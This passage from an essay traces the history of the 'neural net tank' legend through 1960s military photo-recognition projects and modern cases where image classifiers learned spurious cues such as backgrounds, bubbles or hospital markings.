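Branwen's history of the legend requires only that someone from Philco gave a talk at which Fredkin raised his objection, not that the detector failed. Branwen had no record of such a talk and guessed that it took place between about 1960 and 1963. Branwen adds that the engineers could not correct the rumour that followed because their results were secret.

There is a record of a Philco talk in Los Angeles, though a little later. GRID (1964), a magazine for Californian electrical engineers, printed the programme of WESCON, a large electronics convention held in the city that August. The convention's session on pattern recognition included "Aerial Photographic Pattern Recognition", by Neil C. Randall of Philco. The magazine's August issue dates the session to 26 August. The 1968 paper lists a talk by Kanal and Randall at WESCON on the same day, but gives its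 title as "Target Detection in Aerial Photography".

This talk is the best match so far for the one Fredkin remembered. The place is right, and the date is 48 and a half years before his email, which fits his "about half a century ago". The organisers also said that few researchers in pattern recognition used real images, so there can't have been many talks like it. But neither title mentions tanks, and no document shows that Fredkin attended.

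Fredkin's description doesn't fit Philco's machine very well either. He remembered a "random net" that could be trained, while Philco's engineers laid out their patches in a regular pattern, calculated the weights and had a low opinion of learning machines. Fredkin could have confused Randall's talk with another at the same convention. The day before, R. A. Stanford, from a different Philco laboratory, had spoken about "A multi-layer learning network", and the first paper in Randall's own session came from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron.

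### From a question to a legend

Philco's engineers had already written about the Laplacian and brightness in their report of 1962–63. If Fredkin did put his question to Randall in August 1964, it came too late to give them the idea, contrary to Branwen's suggestion that it may have led Philco to use black-and-white pictures in the 1964 paper. Randall could also have answered that the machine discarded overall brightness before classifying. Perhaps he did, and the audience remembered the clever objection better than the technical reply.

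Secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of a correction. The Army's reports were closed, but Philco's engineers were free to discuss their design in public and did so in 1964 and 1968. In a footnote to the 1968 paper, they answer someone at a symposium who had pointed out that newer cameras recorded far more detail, but they don't mention anyone suggesting that their classifier had learned brightness.

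Kanal doesn't mention the story either when he recalls the tank project in a 1991 foreword, published the same year as the television programme was shown. He may never have heard the story, or may not have recognised his own work in it. Either explanation is simpler than secrecy, because engineers have no reason to deny a rumour that doesn't name them. Since both are possible, we can't tell from his silence whether the rumour began with his project.

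The Dreyfus brothers' version of the story has little in common with Philco's work beyond an army, tanks and the early 1960s. In their version, the photographs were taken from the ground and show a wood with tanks partly hidden behind trees, whereas Philco used aerial photographs and its engineers' target of 95% applied only to tanks that were neither hidden nor camouflaged. Some versions do mention aerial photographs, such as those on USS Clueless in 2001 and in Dennis Polis's *God, Science and Mind* (2012), but they are too late to be good evidence that a memory of Philco's work survived. People retelling the story have changed so many details that they could easily have changed the viewpoint too, though by the same argument almost any tank project of the period could be the origin.

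Philco is therefore a plausible source of the talk but an unlikely source of the failure. There are other candidates for both. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a declassified technical report, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background" experiments and an "Adaptive Learning Program", which sounds more like the trained net Fredkin remembered.

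## Other 1960s machines trained on reconnaissance photographs

In the early 1960s the US Army, Navy and Air Force all paid groups other than Philco to build machines that could learn to recognise objects in aerial photographs, and the CIA followed the results. Some of the groups' own reports survive, and they describe the machines, the test pictures and the scores.

### Ships and aircraft on the Mark I Perceptron

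The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo tested Rosenblatt's original machine, the Mark I Perceptron, for the Office of Naval Research. Albert Murray explains in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) that the machine could not use real photographs because its sensors registered only light or dark, which turned a good photograph into "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The team instead traced objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines and put the silhouettes on slides. To imitate a cluttered background, they used a second projector to lay irregular lines or dots over the silhouette.

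The first tests used letters of the alphabet. After training on the letter X, the machine recognised all ten X's in the test, but it also accepted 53 of the 90 other letters as X's, including every E and every O. It did better with simple shapes, and better still when it processed each shape in four positions before classifying it. In one test, this cut false alarms from 27% to 3%.

The team then trained half of the machine to recognise a ship. In another experiment they trained the machine to recognise an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective bank around a parking place. They showed it each kind of picture in 12 positions:

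| Trained to find | Picture shown | Answered "target" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship alone | 12 of 12 |
| Ship | ship over lines | 10 of 12 |
| Ship | ship over dots | 10 of 12 |
| Ship | lines alone | 3 of 12 |
| Ship | dots alone | 0 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | aircraft in revetment | 11 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | aircraft alone | 2 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | empty revetment | 0 of 12 |
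| Aircraft in revetment | sheds and trenches | 0 of 12 |

The weather could not have caused these results, because a filled-in tracing has no sky, shading or exposure. But a machine can still measure the total amount of light in a silhouette, as the perceptron does in Minsky's story. An aircraft in a revetment covers more sensors than an aircraft or a revetment alone, so a machine that only counted covered sensors could have passed most of the second experiment, and all of it if the sheds and trenches also covered fewer sensors. The ship results are harder to explain this way, because the machine rarely mistook the projected backgrounds for a ship, even though Murray describes them as "rather dense".

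The only tanks in the paper are storage tanks. The team trained the machine on a regular grid of dots that represented a tank farm. The machine recognised the grid every time on a plain background, but only 20% of the time among the lines.

### Two briefings in March 1963

*Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, a memo dated 2 April 1963, describes two briefings that intelligence staff attended in March 1963. The CIA released the memo in 2005 after removing the names of the organisations that gave the briefings. The first briefing was about the perceptron and the second about CONFLEX I, a "conditioned reflex" computer. Work on CONFLEX I began in late 1960 under an Air Force contract, and its builders finished a prototype in November 1962. At the briefing they showed it learning to identify pictures of people.

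The memo's writer said that CONFLEX I apparently derived from the perceptron. He found the perceptron researchers thorough but slow, and thought that younger groups like the one behind CONFLEX I might produce the first practical devices. He also said that one of the two programmes would end in June because the Navy could no longer pay for it.

A paper attached to the memo describes the design of an automatic photo interpreter, which would turn each object in a photograph into a silhouette before trying to recognise it. To find the objects, a computer program drew a square frame around every point and calculated the average brightness along the frame, m, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much that brightness varied. The program counted the point as part of an object if its brightness differed from m by at least 2σ and by at least one level on the 16-level brightness scale.

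Suppose m is 4, σ is 1 and the point has a brightness of 7. The difference is 3, which is more than 2σ, so the program marks the point. Doubling every brightness value raises the difference to 6 and 2σ to 4, so the program still marks it. Adding 5 to every value changes neither the difference nor σ. The classifier would therefore have received much the same silhouettes from bright and dim pictures, whereas a fixed threshold might have made Philco's machine sensitive to brightness. Sunshine could still have affected the silhouettes through shadows, and the designers mention difficulties with shadows that join separate objects.

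Another attachment gives results from December 1962. A classifier recognised 59 of 60 "tanks" and correctly rejected 262 of 270 objects that belonged to none of its classes. These scores resemble the early success in the tank story, but the researchers had made the test objects artificially. The "tanks" were probably storage tanks rather than vehicles, since the design paper groups storage tanks with aircraft and buildings.

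A third attachment, from June 1962, explains how to train a tiny perceptron with paper masks. Its writer complains that talk of "random connection", generalisation and learning had obscured how simple the machine was. This makes Fredkin's memory of a "random net" a little more convincing, because people at the time associated perceptrons with random wiring.

### Oil tanks at the Stanford Research Institute

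The Army's Signal Corps paid the Stanford Research Institute to find ways of picking out landscape features and filing them by location. Brain, Childress and colleagues (1960) give road junctions and oil tanks as examples in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*. They were building a small learning machine that would receive an image of 8 by 8 points and at first use the logic of a perceptron.

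Meanwhile they tried simplifying the photographs. They laid a positive transparency over a matching negative, so that the light areas of one cancelled the dark areas of the other. When they separated the two slightly and shone a light through them at an angle from every side, the light passed through only at the edges of objects. This produced an outline drawing with no shades of grey. In one photograph, some larger round tanks kept their outlines, while six smaller ones disappeared.

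The process would have removed most differences in brightness between sunny and dull pictures, but not the effect of shadows. Brain and colleagues noticed that an object visible mainly by its shadow came out as half an outline. They describe no experiments with armoured vehicles.

The work lasted for most of the decade. Munson (1968) reports in *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* that the institute had delivered a later machine, MINOS III, to the Army at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey.

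Military tanks entered the account in 1989, when *Programming Paradigms*, a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, quoted the project's official aim of processing graphical data "for military requirements" and joked that this meant building a machine "to spot tanks in aerial recon photos". The joke is the columnist's own paraphrase, so it is not evidence that the institute trained its machines on tanks. But it shows how easily someone could recast a general military project as a tank detector, and it appeared two years before the earliest broadcast of the tank story.

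The columnist also says there is evidence that Minsky visited the institute's laboratories in the 1960s and knew about the results. The institute could be the unnamed research institution in Minsky's story, but so could many other places.

### The tank test of 1966

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a final report dated 29 April 1966, describes the clearest test on tanks. The CIA removed the names of the contractor and the sponsor from this report too. The engineers wanted to show that their scanner could recognise an object wherever it lay in the picture and whichever way it pointed. They had planned to connect the scanner to a CONFLEX I, but its disc memory broke down, so they simulated that machine on two ordinary computers.

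The scanner moved a narrow slit across a transparency and measured the total light coming through it at each moment. An object made this signal rise and fall, and moving the object elsewhere in the picture made the same rise and fall come earlier or later. The scanner repeated this with slits at many angles, so turning the object mostly changed the order of the signals. Ten electronic filters then compared the signal with ten standard curves and counted how often it matched each one, regardless of when.

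The computer converted each of the ten counts into 100 inputs of plus or minus one, with a higher count giving more pluses. The program learned a weight for each of the 1,000 inputs much as a perceptron does, except that it also changed the weights when its answer was right but not certain enough. It went through the training pictures until it made no errors.

The engineers then tested it on new pictures. The targets were tanks, and the backgrounds were natural terrain and other man-made objects. The tanks were probably armoured vehicles, because the engineers also tested whether turning them affected the score, and there would have been little point in turning a round storage tank.

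The program classified 88.9% of the tanks correctly and 61.4% of the backgrounds. The engineers give a weighted overall score of 84.3%, but not the number of pictures of each kind. The share of tanks, p, follows from the three percentages:

88.9p + 61.4(1 − p) = 84.3

p = (84.3 − 61.4) / (88.9 − 61.4) = 22.9 / 27.5 ≈ 0.83

About 83% of the test items were therefore tanks, and a machine that answered "tank" every time would have scored 83%. The overall figure is almost worthless as evidence that the program could find tanks. The separate figures are more informative:

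| Method | Tanks right | Backgrounds right | Overall | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1966 program | 89% | 61% | 84% | 75% |
| Always answering "tank" | 100% | 0% | 83% | 50% |
| Answering "tank" at random 89% of the time | 89% | 11% | 76% | 50% |

The program had learned something, because random guesses that found as many tanks would have got only 11% of the backgrounds right. But it was still far from useful. In a set of 1,000 photographs, ten of them showing tanks, it would have found about nine of the ten and raised about 380 false alarms.

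A larger set of tests used a different way of processing the scanner's signal. The targets included buildings and roads as well as tanks, and the background was natural terrain. The program correctly classified 362 of 471 targets and 258 of 408 backgrounds, or 71% of the total. Always answering "target" would have scored only 54%, so this lower score is a better result than the 84.3%. However, the total includes tests on pictures the program had already learned, which probably raised the score.

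The engineers weren't very worried about false alarms. They pointed out that falsely reporting missiles in Cuba would have been embarrassing, while missing real ones could have been disastrous.

### "Over-training" and the choice of pictures

In their conclusions, the engineers warn of possible "over-training", because they had trained the program until it made no errors. Some of the training pictures were very poor examples of their class, and the engineers thought that fitting the program to these had distorted its representation of the class as a whole.

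This is a first-hand account of people who trained a tank detector and then doubted what it had learned. But they describe overfitting, whereas the fault in the tank story is dataset bias. Their diagnosis is plausible, because a program with 1,000 inputs and a limited number of pictures could easily overfit.

Dataset bias was possible too. The engineers got their photographs from both the Army and the Air Force, and the backgrounds included woods, shorelines and snow. They don't say whether the tanks and the backgrounds came from the same flights. If the flights were different, the two sets could have differed in season, film or lighting. Overall brightness would probably not have helped the program much, because the filters used a form of correlation. A standard correlation compares the shapes of two curves, and it doesn't change if one curve is doubled or raised by a constant.

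The scores are better evidence against a simple cue. The network in the usual version of the story classifies every held-out photograph correctly, while the 1966 program got nearly four in ten backgrounds wrong. The program may have picked up a weaker accidental pattern in how the photographs were collected, but it can't have found a cue as reliable as the weather in the story.

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* ends with a request for a well-controlled collection of 10,000 to 20,000 images. The engineers suggested that all the companies in the field share a library of film showing each target under varied conditions, including different surroundings, seasons and film quality. A collection like that would have protected a classifier against most of the mistakes in the tank story. They also admitted that companies tended to test their machines on photographs that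 suited them, "since good results promote any program".

### A tank in front of a wood

None of these projects used the scene that the Dreyfus brothers and Minsky describe, a wood photographed with and without tanks. A slightly later project came close. James Rapp of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories presented it at a conference in April 1970, and his paper is in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971). He had 11 photographs of a medium tank just in front of a thick grove of trees, all taken at one site, with the tank turned 30 degrees between pictures.

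Rapp cut 70 small squares from the tank and 64 from the trees and foreground. For each square, he calculated 27 numbers describing how light and dark were distributed in it, and for each number he looked for the threshold that best separated tank from background. He scored each threshold by averaging the percentages of tank and background squares it classified correctly, which avoids the problem with the 84.3%. One number scored 58% and another 74%, on the same squares he had used to choose the thresholds.

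He took two precautions that the army in the story did not. All his background squares came from a photograph that also contained the tank, and he adjusted the numbers so that brightness and exposure time would not affect them. His work also differs from the story in that he did not train a neural network and reported only modest results.

The conference programme lists Minsky as a speaker on the following day. He may have heard about Rapp's tank and trees there and later mixed them up with an older story about a perceptron. That would explain why he remembered a forest while Fredkin remembered a field, but their memories could have differed for many other reasons.

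### More candidates for one talk

These projects weaken Branwen's argument that the field was so small that Fredkin would have heard of any confirmation. Engineers wrote in 1966 that several organisations were working on target recognition. The surviving papers show work for different military sponsors, some of it in reports the public could not read, so Fredkin could have missed one of these groups' results.

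The speaker he heard is also harder to identify. Randall's talk for Philco in August 1964 still fits the city and roughly fits the date. But someone from Cornell, or from the group that built CONFLEX I, would have been more likely to describe a net that learned from examples, and might have travelled to Los Angeles.

More projects also meant more chances for somebody to make the mistake. Yet none of these documents reports that a machine had learned to sort photographs by the weather or by how the film was developed. Their writers were open about other problems, including a broken memory, a noisy scanner, poor training pictures and high rates of false alarms. If the 1966 engineers had discovered that their program was sorting photographs by sunshine, they would probably have reported it, if only to support their request for more pictures.

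## Whether a trained classifier could make this mistake

Somebody in the 1960s could easily have built a weather detector by accident, and the arithmetic for a perceptron is simple enough to do by hand. Brightness alone is less likely to mislead a modern image network, but several such networks have learned to use the ground, bubbles or hospital markings instead of what their makers wanted them to use.

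### Sunshine, cloud and a perceptron

The figures in this example are invented. A photograph consists of 400 points, as on Rosenblatt's machine, and each point has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If a perceptron gives every point a weight of 1/400, its sum is the average brightness of the picture. The photographs of tanks were taken in sunshine, as in the Dreyfus version. Sunny photographs have an average brightness of 0.6 and cloudy ones 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between photographs in each group. The perceptron classifies any picture with an average brightness above a threshold of 0.5 as "tank".

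The threshold is two standard deviations from each average. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 2% of the sunny photographs are too dark to pass it, and about 2% of the cloudy ones are bright enough to pass.

The tank barely changes a photograph's average brightness. If it fills 1% of the frame and is 0.3 darker than the trees behind it, it lowers the average by 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003, which is much less than the ordinary variation between photographs taken in the same weather. If the army took all its pictures in the same weather, even the best brightness threshold would classify only 51% of them correctly.

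These are the perceptron's chances with each kind of photograph:

| Photograph | Average brightness | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine | 0.597 | 97% |
| Empty wood under cloud | 0.400 | 98% |
| Empty wood in sunshine | 0.600 | 2% |
| Tank under cloud | 0.397 | 2% |

The training set and the held-out test contain only the first two kinds, so the perceptron scores nearly 98% on both. If tanks and weather are unrelated in the new photographs, all four kinds are equally common, and its score drops to just under 50%. The score is below 50% because the dark tank shifts the average in the wrong direction.

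With these figures, the classifier would have about a one in twelve chance of getting the perfect score on 100 held-out photographs in Fraser's version. But photographs from a single outing may well be more alike than these figures imply. If the standard deviation were a third smaller, the chance would be better than four in five.

Minsky's version needs even more uniform pictures, because he remembered one set as only "a little darker" than the other. If the two rolls of film differed in brightness by 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the standard deviation was still 0.05, the perceptron would be right only 69% of the time. A perfect score would be possible only if the photographs were nearly identical apart from differences in development.

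Training wouldn't produce exactly equal weights, but it would favour brightness over tanks. A change from cloud to sunshine raises all 400 inputs by 0.2, a total of 80. A tank lowers only four inputs by 0.3, a total of 1.2, and those four may differ between photographs. The builders could remove the brightness cue by subtracting each picture's average before training, and Philco's edge-finding step had much the same effect, but neither method would remove shadows.

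### Tanks on radar

The closest measured case uses MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to compare programs that recognise vehicles. The radar works in any weather, by day or night, so sunshine can't be the cue. Each image shows one vehicle in the middle of a patch of grassland. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at an angle of 17 degrees, then names the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right.

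Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a network could identify vehicles that had been removed from the images. Each image was 128 by 128 pixels, and Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

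The ground around a vehicle therefore reveals a lot about which vehicle it is. But this experiment can't show whether a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also in the image. When Shaya kept only a central square containing the vehicle, another network scored 98.5%, so a network could do well on MSTAR using either the ground or the vehicle.

Shaya cites a study by Belloni and colleagues in which a trained network's score fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle. The network needed both, but some of each drop may have come from the blank areas themselves, because its training images had none.

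Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. They divided every image into the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the background (B), and replaced different combinations of these with faint noise. They then used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team fairly among its members. If f is the network's score for the right answer when it sees only the listed parts, the background contributes

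⅓[f(B) − f(nothing)] + ⅙[f(B,V) − f(V)] + ⅙[f(B,S) − f(S)] + ⅓[f(B,V,S) − f(V,S)]

Each bracket is the improvement from adding the background to whatever is already visible. The fractions make the result the average over all six orders in which the three parts could appear. Li and colleagues tested eight networks, and these four show the range:

| Network | Background | Vehicle | Shadow | Test score |
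|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 96% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98% |

In four of the eight networks, the background contributed more than the vehicle. The network that relied most on the background had the highest test score, so a researcher choosing by score would have picked it.

One of the cues was the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground. Li and colleagues found that this contrast differed between vehicle types, in much the same way in the training and test images. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. To test whether the networks used this cue, the researchers brightened or dimmed the background so that the contrast no longer depended on the vehicle type, and the background's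 share of the decision fell. The larger networks still relied on the background to some extent, apparently because they had also learned the texture of the ground.

### When the ground changes

MSTAR can't show how well these networks work in a different landscape, because its training and test scenes are so similar. Shaya therefore also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In one of its official tests, a network trains on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then must recognise vehicles among factories, city streets and woods. Guessing at random among the 40 types would score 2.5%.

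| What the network sees | Held-out images, same scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the top row, much as in the tank story, the network scored very well on held-out images and far worse on new ones. The other rows show that removing the background raised the score on new scenes by 8 points, so the old association between ground and vehicle had been lowering it. But this recovered only a small part of the 74 points the whole-image network had lost.

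The background may have lowered the score by more than those 8 points. The square around the vehicle was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fitted into a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground. A tighter outline might have raised the score further. But the surroundings also affect how a vehicle looks on radar, so a shortcut probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

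A network that saw only the background scored 63.3% on another of the collection's official tests, which divides the images at random into training and test sets. Shaya points out that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random division puts some of these in each set. The network may therefore have recognised the patch of ground where a vehicle stood. A test on randomly held-out images would have the same weakness as the vault test in Fraser's version.

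### Bubbles, boats and hospital markings

Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles in the alcohol, shows how easily an accidental cue can get into a carefully run laboratory. Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes apparatus that is probably from the same project. The operator dropped an insect into a well of alcohol, and a pump carried it through a tube to a microscope, where a jet of liquid turned it over until the camera had a good view. The equipment controlled the insect's position very well, but the pump and jet could easily have made bubbles.

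For a later collection of about 50 types, the project's software automatically cut each insect out of its background. This would remove any bubbles that weren't touching the insect. The university doesn't mention bubbles, so the researchers may have had other reasons for this. Dietterich gives no scores from before or after he discovered the mistake, so his case is good evidence that the mistake happened but not of how much it reduced accuracy.

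*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also describes a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. One entrant, Gidi Shperber, adapted an existing image network and seemed to have solved the problem almost immediately. The network then failed on the organisers' validation set because it had been predicting the type of fish from the boat. The organisers' photographs exposed the flaw, as the Pentagon's second set does in the tank story, and nobody had to deploy the network to discover it.

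The medical case most like these comes from Dan Piponi, who described it in 2017 as a real example from work. Hospitals specialise in different injuries, and a network meant to diagnose X-rays used the annotations on them to identify the hospital. Piponi gives no figures, but suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 80% of those from the first show a fracture but only 20% of those from the second. A network that identified only the hospital would still score 80% on held-out X-rays from the two, by calling every patient at the first hospital injured and every patient at the second healthy.

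Somebody would have to score the injured and healthy patients separately within each hospital to expose this, because the network would get 80% overall at both. The separate scores would show that it missed every fracture at the second hospital and raised a false alarm for every healthy patient at the first. The tank photographs allowed no such check, since each day supplied only pictures with tanks or only pictures without them. Hospital data often contain enough variety to reveal a shortcut if somebody divides them in the right way.

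Two skin cancer cases are harder to judge. According to press coverage, a classifier built by Esteva and colleagues was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. Winkler and colleagues found that purple marker pen on the skin had a similar effect on a commercial network. Branwen objects that a doctor's concern is useful information and that relying on it may even improve the diagnosis.

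That objection is fair if the network only ever sees photographs taken by specialists. But when a patient photographs a mole at home, no specialist is there to decide whether to include a ruler, so the absence of one is not evidence about the mole. The same network would then be relying on a shortcut.

### Brightness and altered copies

Branwen thinks a modern network is "highly unlikely" to fail in exactly the way the tank story describes. Branwen was writing about the networks of 2017, but most of the reasons apply equally to later ones. Two of them are about brightness. Programmers usually standardise their images before training, which removes most differences in overall brightness. They also train on copies of each picture that have been moved slightly, flipped, recoloured, or made lighter or darker.

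Altered copies would interfere with the perceptron in the first example. If its makers added a random amount between −0.3 and +0.3 to the brightness of each copy, a sunny photograph would stay above the threshold only two times out of three, and a cloudy one would stay below it equally often. Brightness would no longer reliably separate the training pictures, so further training would tend to favour other cues.

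But altering the copies only protects against cues that somebody thought to alter. Shaya stretched the contrast of every radar image to a standard range, flipped some of the copies and moved them by up to eight pixels. The classifier could still identify 73.3% of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone. A flip or a small shift leaves the texture much the same. Pasting the vehicles onto different backgrounds would help more. Some researchers have done this, but they already suspected that the background was a cue.

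Branwen adds that convolutional networks tend to respond to edges and shapes rather than overall averages. This is a good reason to doubt that such a network would simply measure the light, but it could still rely on shadows, grass or bubbles, which also have edges. Shaya's main network was convolutional, as were several that Li and colleagues tested.

### Varied photographs and the Army's test of 2017

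Varied data is a better defence. Image networks often train on more than a million photographs, taken by many people in many places and sorted into a thousand categories. A trick that depends on one photographer's habits won't work on most of those photographs. Branwen argues that networks will therefore tend to rely on general knowledge of shapes rather than tricks that work for only one category.

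Variety doesn't help if most photographers have the same habit. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) describes a network that University of Tübingen researchers had trained to recognise images, including those of a tench, a kind of fish. When they highlighted the areas that mattered most for "tench", they saw human fingers against a green background, because most of the tench photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. Carter, Jain and colleagues found more generally in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that networks with high scores on popular image collections could remain accurate when the features a person would look for were missing.

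In *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions*, US Army researchers Tunick and Meyers (2017) tested a network with this kind of training on photographs of tanks in different conditions. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which took a notebook computer about 32 days. Its confidence that a photograph showed a tank was about 40% for one among tall, dense plants, but only 1.2% for one under dark cloud, and 2.4% and 4.9% for two in snow. It recognised a tank in a sandstorm but completely failed to identify one in rain and mud.

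These comparisons prove little about the effect of weather, because each condition had only one or two photographs, and the tanks also differed in size and position. The researchers discovered by accident how much such details can matter. They had resized or cropped two copies of the same forest photograph separately, and the network ranked its possible answers differently for each.

A larger test used 114 photographs, including six scenes without a tank for each of six settings. Subtracting those leaves 78 photographs with tanks, of which the network recognised 43:

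| Setting | Photographs with a tank | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Grass field | 12 | 11 |
| Desert | 24 | 16 |
| Beach | 10 | 6 |
| City | 10 | 6 |
| Snow | 10 | 2 |
| Forest | 12 | 2 |

The network did worst in a forest, the setting of most versions of the tank story. Trees may have hidden the tanks, or the training photographs may have included few tanks in forests. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by pasting the same tanks, equally visible, into every setting.

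Tunick and Meyers also combined this network with another that recognised places, and counted a success only if the first labelled the image "tank" and the second identified the right setting. The combination raised no false alarms on the 36 empty scenes. With so few scenes, its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 8%, since a system with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of raising none. The network often missed tanks in difficult conditions, but the test gives no sign that it mistook the conditions for a tank.

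### Pretraining

Programmers with only a few hundred pictures seldom train a network from scratch. They usually take one pretrained on a large collection and adjust it. Branwen expects that a network that already detects edges and shapes would not easily lose that ability and rely on brightness alone.

Li and colleagues provide some support for this. Starting with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs raised ConvNeXtTiny's test score on MSTAR from 55% to 98% and made it rely less on the background. But pretraining didn't remove the shortcut. The same network relied on the background for half of its decision, more than any of the others.

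Shaya compared a related network, also pretrained on photographs, with SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images. The two networks did about equally well on whole images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against 73.3% for the other network, and 67.5% against 63.3% on the random ATRNet-STAR test. One might have expected it to score lower than the other network here, because training on radar images would make it rely more on the vehicle.

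Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the experiment doesn't quite prove that. The networks in this comparison trained on images without vehicles, so their scores show how much information each could extract from the ground alone. A network that does this very well might still use the vehicle when there is one. The scores do show that SARATR-X could still use the background after pretraining on radar images. Shaya suggests that pretraining may even have made it better at this, because SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which could have taught it a lot about terrain. Shaya hasn't tested this idea, and the comparison covers only one radar network and one way of training it.

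### What a heatmap would have revealed

A heatmap marks the areas of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Branwen argues that researchers who looked at one would see immediately if their network was ignoring the tank. The software described in *Picasso* makes two kinds of heatmap. Henderson and Rothe demonstrated both on a First World War photograph of Renault tanks, using VGG16, a general image network. The network still identified a tank when they covered parts of the sky, but it became much less certain when they covered parts of the treads. Their second heatmap measured how much a small change at each point would affect the answer, and most of the sensitive points were on the tank.

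This was a sensible demonstration of the software, but it didn't test the tank story, because nobody had trained VGG16 on photographs that paired tanks with one kind of weather. A network's response to one photograph is also weak evidence of how it responds to others.

Covering the sky wouldn't necessarily expose a network that measured brightness, either. If a patch 0.2 darker covered 5% of a typical sunny picture, the average brightness would fall by only 0.01, and the perceptron in the first example would still answer "tank". Covering the treads would be more useful, since it would make no more difference than covering any other area of the same size and brightness. The second kind of heatmap would be clearer still, because a perceptron's sensitivity at each point is its weight there, so with equal weights the whole map would be one shade.

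Heatmaps have revealed real mistakes, including classifiers' reliance on Dietterich's bubbles and the anglers' fingers. They help only if somebody looks at them and acts on what they see. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing in which heatmaps showed that a network relied on the background for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles. Warnings about the background in MSTAR go back to 2004, yet researchers still use the collection as their main benchmark.

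### How badly real networks fail

Branwen accepts that biased data must sometimes produce a network that fails in practice, but doubts that this is common or serious. If it were, people could surely cite plenty of useless systems that had been put into real use, and wouldn't need a legend. MSTAR isn't an example of this, because it is a research collection and not a working weapon. Dietterich's case and the fish competition aren't examples either, since people found the fault before anyone depended on the network.

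But the objection assumes that people would hear about the failures. Armies and companies have little reason to publish theirs, and a system that fails only partly may never attract attention. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, which Branwen quotes, a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another. Shaya's network fell much further when the scenes changed, to 22.8%, but that is still about nine times better than guessing. Both classifiers had learned something about vehicles as well as about their surroundings. The network in the tank story, by contrast, does no better than chance on new photographs because it has learned nothing about tanks.
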